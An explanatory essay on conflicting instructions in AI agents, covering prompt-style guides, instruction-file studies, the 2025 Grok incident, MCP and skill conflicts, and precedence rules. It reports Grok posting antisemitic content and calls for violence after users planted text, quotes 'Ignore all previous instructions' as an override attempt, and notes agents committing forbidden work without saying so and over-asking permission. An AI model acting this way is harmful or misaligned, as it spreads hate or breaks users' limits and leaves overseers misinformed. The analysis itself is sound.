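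The guide reserves words like "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for true invariants, such as safety rules, required output fields and actions that must never happen. For matters of judgement, including when to use a tool, OpenAI prefers rules that explain how to decide. By this standard, neither of Claude Code's instructions about the to-do tool should have been absolute. A decision rule might have been to keep a to-do list for work with several steps, but not to touch it while making a commit.

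OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* reports that in a sample of internal tests on coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% and reduced total tokens by 41–66%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and doesn't describe the text it removed, so the gains could have come from fewer conflicts, less repetition or shorter input.

According to the same guide, GPT-5.6 is more concise than GPT-5.5, so "Be concise" may be unnecessary and can make some answers too short. OpenAI suggests specifying what a short answer must contain, such as the conclusion, the evidence for it and any important caveat. Anthropic's 100-word limit allowed more detail when a task required it, but didn't specify what to keep. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* again tells developers to revisit "be concise" when they change models.

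### A test of project instruction files

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction files help agents solve programming tasks. Two of the four agents were versions of Codex, one running GPT-5.2 and the other GPT-5.1 mini. The others were Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen Code, running an open model.

The researchers took 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a standard collection based on problems reported in popular Python projects. None of those projects had an instruction file from its developers, so they had each agent write one. They built 138 more tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added such files. For each new task, a model wrote a description and tests, and the researchers checked that the tests failed with the original code and passed with the developers' solution.

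Every agent attempted every task without a file and with a file written by a model. The agents also attempted the 138 new tasks with the developers' own files.

| Comparison with no file | Tasks | Average change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| File written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| File written by a model | New tasks | −2% | 0.37 |
| File written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 |

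The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the file had no effect. None of these results is close to the usual threshold of 0.05. But the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038). The effect on cost was clearer. Model-written files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

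The agents did act on the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also searched more, ran more tests and, in the two OpenAI models, used more reasoning tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues suggest the additional instructions made the tasks harder. Descriptions of a repository's layout did not help the agents find the relevant files sooner, and GPT-5.1 mini sometimes searched for an instruction file that was already in its input.

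These results support removing descriptions that an agent can work out from the code, but they are much weaker evidence against rules, because the researchers measured success by whether the tests passed. If a team requires uv and the file gets the agent to use it, the instruction has worked, even though the tests might also have passed with another tool. Removing particular categories of instruction from the model-written files did not change the results, so no one type of rule was clearly harmful. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend keeping instructions that the project's ordinary documentation lacks, such as unusual conventions.

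The experiment covered only Python and used models that their makers have since replaced, and each agent tried each task once per setting. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites other evaluations in which instruction files improved success, reduced running time or made no measurable difference to correctness.

### Where explicit rules still help

A model can learn coding style from nearby code, but not a company's rule against purchases without approval. In its GPT-5.6 guide, OpenAI still recommends requiring confirmation for purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any major expansion of the task. It advises developers to state each rule only once, because repeating "ask first" can make the model request permission for safe, expected actions.

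Some rules work better outside the prompt. Microsoft (2026) recommends keeping a written rule only if a tool can't enforce it, or if the model needs it before choosing how to build something. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in AGENTS.md into automatic checks, reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. It also describes a study of open-source projects with written policies on AI contributions, in which agents without a reminder opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Moving an instruction into a file that the model must choose to open can therefore make it less effective. This is somewhat less of a risk with Claude Code's skills, because the model always has a short description of each one.

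A rule can also settle a conflict between other rules. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra is more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in skills and AGENTS.md, and that conflicting guidance may make it stop work early. OpenAI recommends adding an explicit instruction that the user's request takes priority over a skill.

OpenAI's newest guide, for GPT-6.2, still offers long sample prompts about finishing tasks and writing code. One tells the model to check that its work fully satisfies the request before it finishes, and another tells it not to second-guess itself. OpenAI presents them as separate starting points, but a developer could easily paste both into the same system prompt.

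## Grok in July 2025: instructions about tone against the bot's stated values

Some instructions conflict only in certain conversations, so a developer can read them side by side or test them on ordinary requests and see nothing wrong. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, apparently had such instructions in July 2025. When users of Musk's social network X tag @grok in a thread, the bot replies with a public post. According to xAI, a software update had added some old instructions to the bot's prompt, including one to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. On 8 July, the bot posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler.

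### Sixteen hours on X

xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts two months earlier, after another failure. On 14 May somebody changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated threads. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a question about a baseball player's salary. As Czopek recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (2025), xAI promised to put the prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review.

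In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and on 4 July he announced that xAI had improved it significantly. Two days later, the company added several lines to the public prompt. *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes a line telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another line told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated".

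xAI's later explanation concerns a different change, made the following night:

| Pacific time, 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | An update adds old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| 8 July, morning | xAI notices the replies and begins to investigate |
| 8 July, 3:13 p.m. | xAI turns the bot off on X |
| 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises and publishes its explanation |

xAI located the fault in a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning code that runs before the model receives its input. The instructions were "deprecated", so xAI had retired them but left them in the code, and the update appended them by accident. They were active for 16 hours. xAI insisted that the fault was independent of the language model itself.

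Czopek describes some of the posts. An account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently set up to provoke people, had called children who died in a Texas flood "future fascists". Grok responded with an antisemitic remark about the surname. When a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with the problem, Grok named Hitler. It also embraced the name "MechaHitler". The bot stayed online for at least three hours after xAI noticed something was wrong.

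### Three lines about tone

xAI listed about a dozen appended instructions and named three as responsible. It had found them through "multiple ablations and experiments", according to the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

One line began "You tell it like it is" and added that Grok was not afraid to offend the politically correct. Such frankness would help a user who wants an honest opinion of a business plan. But the line also removes a reason for holding back, because the model may treat offending people as acceptable, or even as a sign that it is doing its job.

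Grok's instructions in July 2025 included "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." Most chatbots need something like this. A question in Spanish should get an answer in Spanish, and a joke about baseball shouldn't get a lecture. But the instruction doesn't distinguish between style and opinion, so if a post is contemptuous of Jews, a reply that reflects its tone and context is likely to express the same contempt.

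The remaining line told Grok to reply "just like a human", to "keep it engaging" and to avoid repeating what the user's post had already covered. Avoiding repetition saves space on a site where Grok's replies are often shorter than 450 characters. In a hateful thread, though, a refusal is not very engaging, a correction usually has to repeat the claim it corrects, and a human who joins in the same spirit probably agrees with the thread.

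The same appended block included an instruction to stick strongly to Grok's "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality". Grok can match the mood of the baseball thread and still be truthful and neutral. If the earlier posts in a thread blame Jews for something, it can't both match their mood and stay neutral. xAI concluded that the three lines led Grok to ignore its core values to engage the user, and to follow earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. No line stated outright that the values took priority over the tone, although written priority rules don't always work.

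The problem can also get worse as a thread continues, because each hateful reply Grok posts becomes part of the context for the next one. After Grok named Hitler, a user asked why he would be effective, and Grok answered by describing the Holocaust's methods. In its statement, xAI mentioned only leanings that users had introduced, but the bot was probably matching its own posts as well.

### An old block and a new prompt

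The ablation is useful evidence because xAI could run the actual system with and without each line. But the company didn't publish its scores, its test posts or the number of trials, and it didn't say whether any of the three lines caused the behaviour on its own. As with Anthropic's word limits, the harm may also have depended on the rest of the prompt.

There is some reason to suspect a combination of causes. xAI had presumably used the retired instructions before without an incident like this one. At least one of those instructions was public by May, when *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that they described Grok as "extremely skeptical", a phrase that also appears in the appended block. On 8 July the old block was running alongside the lines from 6 July, and perhaps with a changed model.

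The new prompt allowed politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, but the old block ruled out links and citations in the reply. A model that followed both could make such a claim without showing readers the evidence for it.

xAI removed both. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reports that people noticed the deletion of the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub after the outburst. The company's explanation blamed only the old block. Since both were gone when the bot returned, its better behaviour afterwards doesn't show which one mattered.

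### Provocation, training and testing

Before xAI gave its explanation, many observers blamed the public lines. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (2025), Lucas Hansen of CivAI, a nonprofit that informs the public about AI, also attributes the political shift to those lines. His explanation is closer to xAI's than it looks, because one of the three lines xAI blamed was an invitation to offend people.

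The New York Times later tested how the published prompts affected Grok's answers. As The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes, reporters gave the model xAI's successive system prompts and asked it 41 political questions. By 11 July, more than half of its answers had moved to the right. A version without those prompts gave much more neutral answers. A few lines can therefore change Grok's politics without new training, but not very precisely, since about a third of the answers had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). The test also didn't include the retired instructions or a hateful thread, and a shift to the right on a survey question is much less extreme than praising Hitler.

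Others thought the prompt was too weak to explain the behavior. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely explanation. The blogger thezvi, in *No, Grok, No*, was confident that adding the "politically incorrect" line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and presumed by default that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) was responsible. Both commented before xAI disclosed the old block, so they were judging one fairly mild sentence. Their argument is weaker when applied to a dozen instructions that included the three about tone.

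The strongest evidence against a training fault is that the private version of Grok, which users reach through a separate tab, reportedly behaved normally. If both versions used the same model, the difference must have come from the prompt or the surrounding software. But the two versions may have used different models. Read, in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, reports a suspicion that xAI had quietly put its next model, Grok 4, on X before the official launch on 9 July. The evidence is a reply in which Grok answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk. The reply is suggestive at most, though none of the three lines explains it.

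Two other observations fit xAI's account poorly. thezvi reproduces an exchange in which Grok agreed that a particular group was injecting subversive themes into Hollywood films and named Jewish executives. thezvi places this exchange after the 4 July upgrade and before the worst posts. If it also came before 11 p.m. on 7 July, the old instructions can't have caused it. Engadget reports that some replies on 8 July contained Nazi references nobody had asked for. Matching a thread's tone wouldn't explain those, unless the prompting was hidden. thezvi warns that users could hide instructions to Grok in their messages, so a screenshot may not show everything the model received.

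Musk attributed the posts to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Messing thought this was partly right but did not account for all the posts.

Whatever the cause, xAI's checks failed to stop it. The company said it normally tests Grok's special prompt and tools against the range of personas found on X, but it didn't say whether it tested the 7 July update this way. If xAI tested only the prompt it meant to use, it didn't test the text the model received. Even a test of the right text might have missed the conflict if few of the simulated threads were hateful. Messing would also have expected a separate program to detect hate speech in the replies. xAI said on 8 July that it had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts, which suggests that any earlier filter was inadequate.

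### What outsiders could check

The public repository let people confirm some of this story within hours, but it was least informative about the part xAI blamed.

| Part of the story | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Lines added on 6 July and later deleted | The wording and the changes, on GitHub |
| "Extremely skeptical" | The wording, in the prompts published in May |
| "You tell it like it is" | Nothing; the line is missing from the published history |
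| The update and its 16 hours | Only whether the posts and the shutdown fit the times |
| The ablations | Nothing beyond xAI's summary |
| No fault in the model | Very little, because the training data and the model's updates were private |

Willison pointed out the missing line in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. He also noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use. That would keep the public copy current, but it might not have revealed the old block if the code added it after the published prompt had left the repository. In that case, xAI would have had to publish the finished text that reached the model, or the code that assembled it.

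Grok's own explanations can't establish why it produced the posts, because a chatbot has no reliable access to how its makers configured it. On 8 July it attributed them to "an earlier model iteration", which contradicts xAI's later statement that the model wasn't at fault.

### Later changes and incidents

xAI deleted the old block, restructured the system and replayed the threads that had triggered the posts, to confirm that the fault was gone. It also reported that it had added monitoring and new checks before release.

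The name "MechaHitler" soon reappeared for a different reason. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web, found the meme about itself and answered with that. When asked for an opinion, it sometimes looked up Musk's. Willison (2025) records that xAI responded by adding lines that required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Both problems occurred without the retired instructions, when the model took other people's text as a guide to what it should be.

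Wyatt Walls, who tests language models and is quoted by thezvi, observed that shortly before the outburst, xAI had removed lines that told Grok to be cautious about posts on X and search results. A copy of Grok 4's prompt, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), tells the model to assume that subjective viewpoints from X users and the media are biased. xAI may therefore have thought misplaced trust in posts was part of the problem, although its explanation mentioned only the instructions about tone and offence.

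Accounts differ on whether xAI removed Grok's permission to make "politically incorrect" claims. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI appeared to have removed it. The copy of the prompt dated 13 July still has it, but requires empirical evidence for such claims. The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that included the permission. xAI kept separate prompts for different versions of Grok, so these accounts may describe different files. If the permission returned to the bot on X without another outburst, it was probably not enough by itself to cause the first one.

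Grok doesn't always adopt the tone of a hostile thread. *@GrokSet* (2026), a collection of conversations with the bot on X, includes a heated exchange about violence and race in which Grok replied with statistics. This is one selected example, so it can't show how often Grok responds this way.

In August 2026, users got Grok to post false accusations against Musk and a call to kill him. According to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), they had planted the claims in their own profiles. The incident can't confirm the earlier ablation, because it was an attack and xAI had replaced both the model and the prompt since 2025. But it does show that deleting three lines about tone had not stopped Grok from repeating what strangers on X wrote.

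The company's GitHub page, now named SpaceXAI, still has the prompts for the bot on X. In July 2026 the company also released the source code of its coding agent, Grok Build. Willison examined that code with the help of Claude Code. Outsiders can search it for a retired instruction that an update might switch back on, but they can't do that with the prompt repository for the bot on X.

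## Tools and extensions from different makers in one agent

xAI wrote both Grok's retired instructions and its newer prompt, so its engineers could test the two together and delete either one. Users of coding agents often add extensions, such as MCP servers and skills, from several other companies. No single organisation has then written all the text the model receives, and probably nobody has tested that particular combination.

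### How a tool maker's text reaches the model

When a user connects an MCP server, the harness requests the server's list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and accepted inputs, and may add general instructions. The harness merges the lists from all connected servers, and the model chooses which tool to call.

For example, the instructions for Anthropic's documentation server include the line "prefer information returned by this server over prior knowledge". This is sensible because the model's training data may be out of date. But if a company also runs an internal server with guidance on Claude Code, and its instructions contain the same line, the model has no instruction about which server to prefer when their information conflicts.

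Neither author could have noticed this. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's tool list to depend on what the user has permission to see, but not to vary between connections. Each request must state the protocol version, the client program and its capabilities, but it doesn't have to mention the other connected servers. The separation is partly deliberate, since Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2025) describes a host program that connects to several servers while keeping security boundaries between them. A company may not want the maker of one tool to learn which other tools the company uses.

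A server also gives every model the same tool description. In September 2025, Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* noted that OpenAI recommended putting examples in tool descriptions but warned that examples might make reasoning models perform worse. The server's author has to choose one version for both reasoning models and other models.

### Three routes to GitHub

Microsoft Research calls it "tool-space interference" when reasonable tools or agents make the whole system less effective by being present together. The system may take more steps, use more tokens, recover badly from errors or fail at the task.

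Its main example is Magentic-One, a team of agents where an orchestrator assigns work to four others that write code, run terminal commands, browse the web and read files. The team can already reach GitHub through the browser or the `git` command. Adding an agent with GitHub's MCP server gives it a third route, and the orchestrator has to choose among the three routes at every step.

Suppose the team has to fix the login bug on a new branch, a separate line of changes, in a private repository:

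1. The orchestrator asks the GitHub agent to create the branch, which now exists on GitHub.
2. It asks the terminal agent to fix the bug. The copy on that computer is still on the main branch, so the agent commits the fix there.
3. It asks the browsing agent to check the new branch. The MCP server has permission to see the repository, but the browser isn't logged in, so GitHub reports that the page doesn't exist.

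The orchestrator might conclude that the first step failed and create another branch, even though each tool has worked as described. The Bellcore benchmark includes similar conflicts among telephone features on different machines. Microsoft Research offers its example as an illustration and doesn't report how often such failures happen.

Magentic-One's developers could prevent many of these mistakes while they controlled every part. Easterbrook and Payne explain in *Tool-space Interference* that if the orchestrator chose the wrong agent, the developers could give the orchestrator examples or change either agent's tools and prompts. A user who adds an outside server would have to notice the overlap and write a rule, such as to use the terminal for all branch changes.

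### A survey of 1,470 servers

Microsoft Research also examined servers that anyone could install in mid-2025. It took a sample from Smithery, a catalogue of more than 7,000 servers, and collected popular entries from Docker's MCP Hub by hand. The researchers tried to start each server, discarded those that were empty or failed to start, and removed duplicates with identical features. This left 1,470 servers.

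A program called MCP Interviewer recorded each server's tools and had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, plan test calls to each one. Most servers had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256, twice the number OpenAI then accepted in one request.

The survey found that 775 of the 12,643 tools it analysed, roughly 6%, shared a name with another tool. The most common shared name was "search", which appeared on 32 servers, followed by "get_user" and "execute_query", on 11 servers each.

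Two servers in a catalogue that share a tool name cause trouble only if someone connects both. If a user picked two of the 1,470 servers at random, the chance that both had a tool called "search" would be about 1 in 2,200. But people don't choose servers at random, and someone who does a lot of research may well want several search services. The survey has no data on which servers people install together, so the real rate could be much higher or lower.

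Many of the most popular servers require a login, so the program could often read their tool descriptions but not test the tools. It successfully called 1,312 tools, about a tenth of the total. The researchers also didn't give agents tasks to complete with different combinations of servers, so the figure of 775 is a count of conditions that might lead to interference, not of observed failures.

### Identical names and similar meanings

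*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* calls name collisions merge errors, because each server's tool list is correct and the ambiguity appears only when a harness joins the lists. The harness can't pass on both tools under the same name, because the model makers' services reject such requests, according to Easterbrook and Payne.

Microsoft Research found two ways of handling tools that have the same name. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, raised an error, so the developer had to rename or remove a tool. Claude Code adds a prefix containing the server's name. If a user connects servers named "docs" and "tracker" that each have a `search` tool, the model sees `mcp__docs__search` and `mcp__tracker__search`.

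The harness then has to use the prefix correctly. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found that Cursor, a code editor with an agent, added prefixes but always called whichever tool came first in its list, even if the model had chosen the other.

A longer name can also disable a rule that refers to the shorter one. Claude Code lets users set up hooks, commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before a tool call. Suppose an administrator writes a hook to check calls to every tool whose name begins with `mcp__database-tools__`. A developer then installs the `database-tools` server as part of a plugin, a package of extensions. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* explains that the tools' names now begin with `mcp__plugin_` and the plugin's name, so the hook doesn't run when the agent calls them.

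Prefixes don't help with tools that have different names but similar purposes, because a prefix only identifies the server each tool comes from. The survey's examples include `brave_web_search`, `tavily_web_search` and `duckduckgo_web_search`. If a programmer asks the agent to look up an error message, any of these will do, and often the choice won't matter. But if the programmer's employer has approved only one of the services for confidential queries, the agent could send the error message to the wrong company and still return a good answer.

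### Three kinds of conflict between extensions

Microsoft's *How to diagnose conflicts between AI agent extensions* (2026), published in June, goes beyond names and describes three kinds of conflict.

A vocabulary collision occurs when two tools' descriptions match the same request. For example, one description may say "manage authentication settings" and another "configure identity and access". If a developer asks the agent to set up authentication for an app, the model has to guess which product the developer means. Microsoft recommends that tool makers use product names and specific terms. This helps if the request or the repository identifies the product, but does little if the developer has two suitable products installed and mentions neither.

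Guidance conflicts occur when an extension's instructions contradict those of the repository or of another extension.

Microsoft calls the remaining kind resource competition. For example, three skills may all cover "deploy". The model might use all three, choose an unsuitable one, or use one and assume that skill has also done the work of the other two. Even when two tools return accurate information, such as a detailed reference and a beginner's guide, the model may combine two incompatible ways of writing the same code.

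The categories overlap, since two skills that compete for "deploy" probably also have similar descriptions. Microsoft reports that one extension it measured helped by itself but made results worse when even one other extension was present, a problem that shows up only when extensions are tested together. The article doesn't give the figures.

### Version 3 in a version 2 repository

In Microsoft's example of a guidance conflict, a company's tool description includes the instruction "always use the v3 SDK", but the repository's instruction file requires version 2 for compatibility with older software. The SDK here is a library that lets a program use the company's service.

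Suppose the login bug is in code that uses this library. The programmer asks for a fix, and the model calls the tool for help. It could then do any of the following:

- Follow the tool description and write version 3 code. The installed library is version 2, so the code fails. If the agent upgrades the library to make the new code work, it may break other parts of the program.
- Follow the instruction file and write version 2 code. This satisfies the team, but if the tool returns only version 3 examples, the model has to translate them or rely on what it learned in training.
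- Mix the two, perhaps by using a version 3 function name with version 2 settings.

According to Microsoft, the outcome depends on the order and wording of the instructions and on what the model learned about the library in training. It may change from one run to the next.

Both instructions are reasonable. The tool maker doesn't want new customers to start with an outdated version, and the team has older software to support. But "always" only suits projects that are free to choose their version. The tool maker could fix this by recommending version 3 for new projects and the installed version for existing ones. It can do this without seeing every customer's repository, as long as it expects some to differ from its own examples.

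A namespace or prefix would not help here, because there is only one tool and so no name conflict. A rule giving the repository's instructions priority could settle which version to write, if the model followed it, but the tool would still return version 3 examples.

### Names in the 2026 standard

In 2025 Microsoft Research asked for formal namespaces in MCP, which would make the provider part of a tool's identity. The revision announced on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) doesn't include them. It recommends a length and a set of characters for tool names, and that each name be unique within its server. Under the protocol, programs that combine several servers should tell identical names apart themselves, for instance with a prefix, and should not rely on a server's self-reported name, since two servers may have the same one.

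OpenAI offers namespaces in its own service. In an example from OpenAI's *Tool search*, a developer groups functions for customer records and orders under the name "crm". Within one application, namespaces separate functions that have the same name, but another company's agent won't necessarily use the same groups.

The IETF's *An IANA Registry for Model Context Protocol Tool Surface Names* (2026) proposes a central register of tool names. The IETF develops internet standards, but this document is an individual proposal. It recommends vendor prefixes but doesn't require them. A register could stop two makers from claiming the same name, but it wouldn't help a model choose between two web search tools.

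### Loading tools on demand

Many agents no longer give the model every tool description at the start. According to guidance from the Model Context Protocol, loading a large collection of tools in advance takes about 150,000 tokens, while loading only what a task needs takes about 2,000. Claude Code now loads tool descriptions on demand by default. The model initially sees the tools' names and the servers' general instructions, and it searches for full descriptions when it needs them. In OpenAI's version, the model initially sees the name and description of each namespace or server, but not the functions inside.

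Loading on demand removes much of the overhead of having many tools. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, reports that teams at Prime Video could add tools to a shared server without burdening agents doing unrelated work. Loading on demand also keeps irrelevant instructions away from the model. If a programmer asks only for a spelling correction, the model doesn't need to load the description that requires version 3.

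But when the programmer asks for the login fix, the model searches for the authentication tool and loads that same sentence. The version conflict is therefore absent only from tasks it wouldn't have affected. Servers' general instructions still load at the start, so any contradictions among them remain.

Claude Code also truncates each tool description and each server's instructions at 2KB, roughly 2,000 characters. If the tool maker puts its exception for older projects at the end of a long description, the model may receive "always use the v3 SDK" without the exception. Anthropic advises authors to put critical details near the beginning.

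A model that searches for tools may also fail to find the one it needs, which OpenAI lists as a tradeoff. *Skill Roulette* reports a related result on a benchmark of 80,000 skills, where hiding the skills' full text from the selection programs reduced the programs' accuracy by 37 to 44 percentage points. A short description saves tokens partly by leaving out details that could distinguish one skill from another.

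The people who run an agent can sometimes add those details. *AT-AT* (2026) describes a system that rewrites tool descriptions after analysing records of agent runs. For one company's tools, it added that one search tool should be used only when the exact section to search was known, and that another tool covered documents and code but not live incidents. The tools' original makers could hardly have written the first instruction, because it sends the model to other search tools when the section is unknown.

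### Two skills for the same job

Skills have a similar problem because the model also chooses them from short descriptions. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, studied what happens when two skills do the same job. They first worked out which skills Claude Code would load in 20,947 public repositories. Nearly one in four installed skills did the same job as another skill in the same installation. This is better evidence of actual overlap than the names in a catalogue, although the sample omits most of the personal skills and plugins that developers add on their own computers.

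They then tested 312 pairs with three Claude models. For each pair, a model wrote a realistic request that named neither skill. The agent attempted the request with only the original skill, with the rival added, and with an unrelated skill added instead.

Adding the rival skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for the unrelated skill. Task completion didn't fall, but the agent met 5.6 percentage points fewer of the requirements that only the original skill contained, such as a team's report format.

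One project's skill for saving a handoff note forbade any change to the repository's commit history. With only this skill installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the note and committed nothing. When a similar skill was also installed, the model used that one instead and committed the work. Both runs produced a note, so a test that checked only for the note would have passed both. Of the 113 runs in which the agent used the rival skill instead of the original, only one ended with a reply that named the skill used.

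Yan and colleagues raised Claude Code's limit on the total length of its skill list so that Claude Opus 5 could compare both descriptions. Under the normal limit, almost all the lists shown to the model would have lost at least one of the two. Ordinary users might therefore get different results, and the model might overlook a skill more often.

Other studies suggest that overlooking skills is common. *Skill-Use* (2026) tested libraries of up to 30 skills and found that in most failed runs with the larger libraries, the model used no skill. It rarely chose a wrong one, and did so mainly when descriptions were broad and overlapping. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that models chose correctly over 90% of the time with up to 20 skills, but about 20% with 200. Yan and colleagues saw more substitution than *Skill-Use* because they deliberately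 paired skills that did the same job. Removing duplicates would help with substitution, but a large library of different skills could still be hard to search.

Even identical names don't have a common rule. Yan and colleagues compared what four products do when a project's skill and a user's personal skill share a name:

| Product | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | The personal skill replaces the project's |
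| Gemini CLI | The project's skill prevails |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | The project's skill prevails |
| Codex | The model sees both |

Two team members with the same files could therefore get different instructions. Under Claude Code's rule, the personal skill removed the project's skill from the list in every test, but the model still found and read the project's files in 29.2% of the runs.

Yan and colleagues also tried a hook that blocked the model's first attempt to read the rival skill and directed it to the original. The model switched in 96% of cases, and the agent met more of the original skill's requirements. Like the feature managers in telephone networks, the hook intervenes at runtime. It works only if someone has already decided which skill should take priority.

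### Compared with rival telephone suppliers

Like rival telephone suppliers, the makers of MCP servers and skills can't test every combination. But anyone who installs these extensions can read much of their text, and the harness has to read all of it to pass it on. A harness maker could therefore compare the descriptions and warn a user about two skills for the same job. The telephone suppliers' secrecy made that kind of comparison difficult. Even then, the code behind a remote server can remain private, so the comparison wouldn't cover everything an extension does.

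Installation is less controlled in agents than in telephone networks, where the company could refuse a combination of features it knew to be harmful. A programmer can connect a new server to an agent with one command, and the server's maker may change its tools later. The harness maker is best placed to see the resulting combination, but it doesn't necessarily know which search service an employer has approved or why a team still uses version 2.

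Tool makers may also want the model to choose their tools over others. Yan and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes to a tool's description increased its use more than tenfold. Such a maker therefore has a reason to write "always use this tool", even if a more modest description would cause fewer conflicts.

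## Which instruction prevails: written rules and measured behaviour

A precedence rule determines which instruction prevails when two conflict, for example when a tool's maker calls for version 3 of a library but a team requires version 2. AI companies have written several such rules, but language models may not follow them as reliably as telephone exchanges followed theirs.

### OpenAI's chain of command

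OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its chain of command gives every instruction a level of authority based mainly on who wrote it. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers.

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What overrides it |
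|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | Root |
| Developer | The company that builds an application on the model | Root and system |
| User | The person using the application | All the levels above |
| Guideline | OpenAI's adjustable defaults | All the levels above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Ignored unless a higher instruction gives it authority |

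OpenAI reserves the system level for itself, so another company's system prompt ranks as a developer message.

The model should gather every instruction that might apply to the request, then drop any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. It should follow the rest. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that gives hints but never the full solution. A student types "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the solution step by step. This conflicts with the developer's higher-level instruction, so the tutor should keep giving hints.

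A higher-priority instruction can also override one that conflicts with its purpose. If a developer sets up an assistant for recipes and a user asks for sports news, the model should steer the user back to cooking, even though the developer didn't forbid sports.

Guidelines are easier to override. A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company wanted a fairly small set of fixed rules and a larger set of defaults, to leave users and developers as much freedom as safety allows.

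OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* compares the developer's message to a function and the user's message to the values passed to it. The comparison fits when a student gives the tutor an equation, but it fits less well when the student also gives the tutor a rule, because a value passed to an ordinary function can't override the function's definition.

### Instructions at the same level

If two root principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. At the other levels, an instruction in a later message replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. For example, if a user asked for short answers earlier but now wants a full explanation of a login bug, the model should give the full explanation. When the model can't tell whether the user has changed the subject, OpenAI wants it to assume that the earlier context still matters if that is plausible.

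Under the chain of command, a model weighing a specific instruction against a general one should consider what the author meant, because the specific one doesn't automatically take priority. Often the specific instruction is an exception, as when a developer asks for plain text everywhere and a table in the monthly report. But if a user has told an agent never to delete files without asking and later asks it to tidy the project folder, the later, more specific request probably doesn't permit it to delete files without asking. OpenAI tells the model to be cautious when the user's goals are unclear, and to ask before doing anything with serious consequences if an instruction may be a mistake.

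### Company, team and personal instructions

The chain of command has one level for developers and one for users. Coding products need finer distinctions, because an employer, a team and an individual programmer may each write instructions, and a large repository may have different rules for different folders.

Claude Code applies its settings in a fixed order, which Anthropic illustrates with the one-line tips that appear while the agent is working. If a programmer turns the tips off in their general settings but the team's shared settings for a project turn them on, the tips appear in that project. The programmer can turn them off again in a private settings file for the project. If the company's policy turns them on, the programmer can't turn them off in any of their own files. The order has exceptions, since the program usually combines lists, such as lists of permitted commands, instead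 of choosing one.

Instruction files have no such order. Anthropic lets a company install a file that is exempt from the setting programmers use to exclude other files, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it when it conflicts with a personal or project file.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, almost reverses the order of Claude Code's settings. On its website, GitHub gives personal instructions the highest priority, then the repository's, then the organization's, and sends all of them to the model. Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* has a similar order, also with the organization last. This order suits matters of taste, such as how much explanation a programmer likes, but it is harder to justify for security guidelines, which GitHub suggests as a use for organization instructions.

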